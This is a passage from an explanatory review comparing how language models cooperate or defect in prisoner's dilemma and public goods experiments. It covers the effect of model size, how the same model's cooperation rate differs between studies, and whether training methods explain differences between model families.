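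Selfish strategies do better in larger groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write selfish and public-spirited strategies for three group dilemmas. One was a public goods game in which the pool doubles, so each point contributed returns 0.5 points to the contributor in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Players saw how many others had cooperated but not who, so they couldn't punish a particular free rider. In a simulated population of 512 users who copied more successful neighbours, the larger groups ended up mostly selfish and poor. When all of a group's strategies came from one model, how well the group did varied substantially between the three models.

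### Does size make models more cooperative?

*LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post about a tournament between more than 100 models, reports that larger models in the same series defect less. The tournament consisted of about 10,000 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, roughly two for each pair of models. The post also reports that defection alone doesn't bring success, since the correlation between a model's defection rate and its win rate was below 0.5.

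The post does not report defection rates for individual models, the payoffs, the number of rounds or the prompt wording. GLM-4.5 often got draws through persuasion, so the players could evidently exchange messages, which the other experiments here do not allow. Ranking models by wins instead of points also favours models that always defect.

Affonso's rates partly support the idea that larger models cooperate more. After an opponent cooperated, GPT-4.1 Nano cooperated 35 per cent of the time, Mini 63 per cent and the full GPT-4.1 model 72 per cent. Claude 4.5 Haiku cooperated 69 per cent of the time, Sonnet 89 per cent and Opus 90 per cent. But Gemini 3 Flash cooperated more than Gemini 3 Pro (84 and 78 per cent). The companies don't publish the sizes of these models, so the names are only a rough guide to size.

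In the one-shot games of Tewolde and colleagues, small and large recent models all defected. In repeated games, a larger model might cooperate more because it is better at anticipating a partner's retaliation, or because it has a stronger habit of cooperating. The last round can help separate these explanations because the partner can no longer retaliate. Among the large models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 stopped cooperating in that round, while Opus 4.6 continued.

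### The same model in different experiments

Cooperation rates can differ as much between experiments on the same model as between models. The table gives the rates, in per cent, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash in five settings that differ in the game, the prompt or both.

| Setting | Study | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot prisoner's dilemma, told to maximise points | Kundu and colleagues | About 0 | About 0 |
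| Same game and goal, told the other player is 80 per cent similar | Kundu and colleagues | 70 | 100 |
| Ten cooperation games, no stated goal | Affonso | 39.8 | 56.8 |
| Ten rounds against itself, penalties and personas | Huynh and colleagues | 37 to 45 | Not tested |
| One-shot safety stories, cooperated on both sides | Cobben and colleagues | Not tested | 18 |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because they have the same payoffs and goal and differ only in the information about the other player. That information raised Haiku's cooperation rate by about 70 points, as much as the gap between the highest and lowest rates among Affonso's 25 models. Each of Haiku's rates comes from only ten replies, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

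The first and third rows differ in more than one way. Affonso's games last several rounds, cover more than the prisoner's dilemma and come without an instruction to maximise points. Tewolde and colleagues separated out the effect of repetition for Gemini 3 Flash by keeping the goal and the four dilemmas the same. Its average payoff rose from 9 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation in one-shot games to 63 per cent with a fixed partner, and from 13 to 65 per cent without reasoning. Repetition was therefore enough for a large change, although these payoffs also depend on how the partners played. There is no matching test for Haiku.

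Haiku's similar rates in the third and fourth rows are averages of quite different behaviour, so they do not amount to a replication. The fourth row comes from the rescaling study, whose journal version is *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026). It combines players with cooperative and selfish personas, who cooperated in 47 and 27 per cent of decisions respectively at one payoff scale. In the third row, Affonso's Haiku had no persona and met many kinds of opponent.

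The last row uses a stricter measure than the others, but Gemini 3 Flash was also far less cooperative on it than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 75 per cent. The gap between the two models depends on the setting. They were much closer in Affonso's games, at 56.8 and 69.0 per cent, and in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games, where both nearly always defected.

Llama 3.3 70B is an even clearer example of why a label based on one experiment should not be applied to a model in general. In Affonso's experiment, it cooperated more after a defection (22.2 per cent) than after cooperation (14.3 per cent), which Affonso calls "anti-reciprocal". With Pal and colleagues' prompt, the same model played a forgiving form of tit-for-tat.

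A model's family name can also be a poor guide to how often it cooperates. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Qwen cooperated in every round, with both fixed and changing partners, while Microsoft's Phi cooperated in 28 per cent of decisions with a fixed partner. But Qwen 3.5 Flash cooperated in about half of its decisions in Affonso's games, and Qwen3 235B never cooperated in Backmann and colleagues' neutral prisoner's dilemma.

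### Training as a possible explanation

Affonso and Zúñiga Bolívar both suggest that training explains why Anthropic's models cooperate so often. They point to constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Affonso writes that other companies rely more on rewarding answers that people prefer.

Affonso's main supporting evidence is the wording of the models' replies. The Claude models' replies resemble one another more than they resemble those of other companies' models, and they mention fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often. OpenAI's small models don't share a similar resemblance. However, the comparison uses word frequencies, and a model that has decided to cooperate will naturally write more about mutual benefit, so some of the similarity in wording may reflect the similarity in choices.

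The explanation also doesn't account for why Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperates less than Opus 4.5, which comes from the same company, even after the correction for opponents. Nor does it explain why OpenAI and Google, which Affonso places in the same group, moved in opposite directions with their small models. Developers also change the training data, model size and amount of reasoning practice between versions, often without publishing the details.

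No study here varied only the training method. An experimenter could do so by giving copies of one base model different kinds of post-training and having them play the same opponents with the same prompts. Liu and colleagues' comparison of training stages in *CoopShift* comes closest, but it includes no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google's Gemini line, so it can't explain why those families differ.
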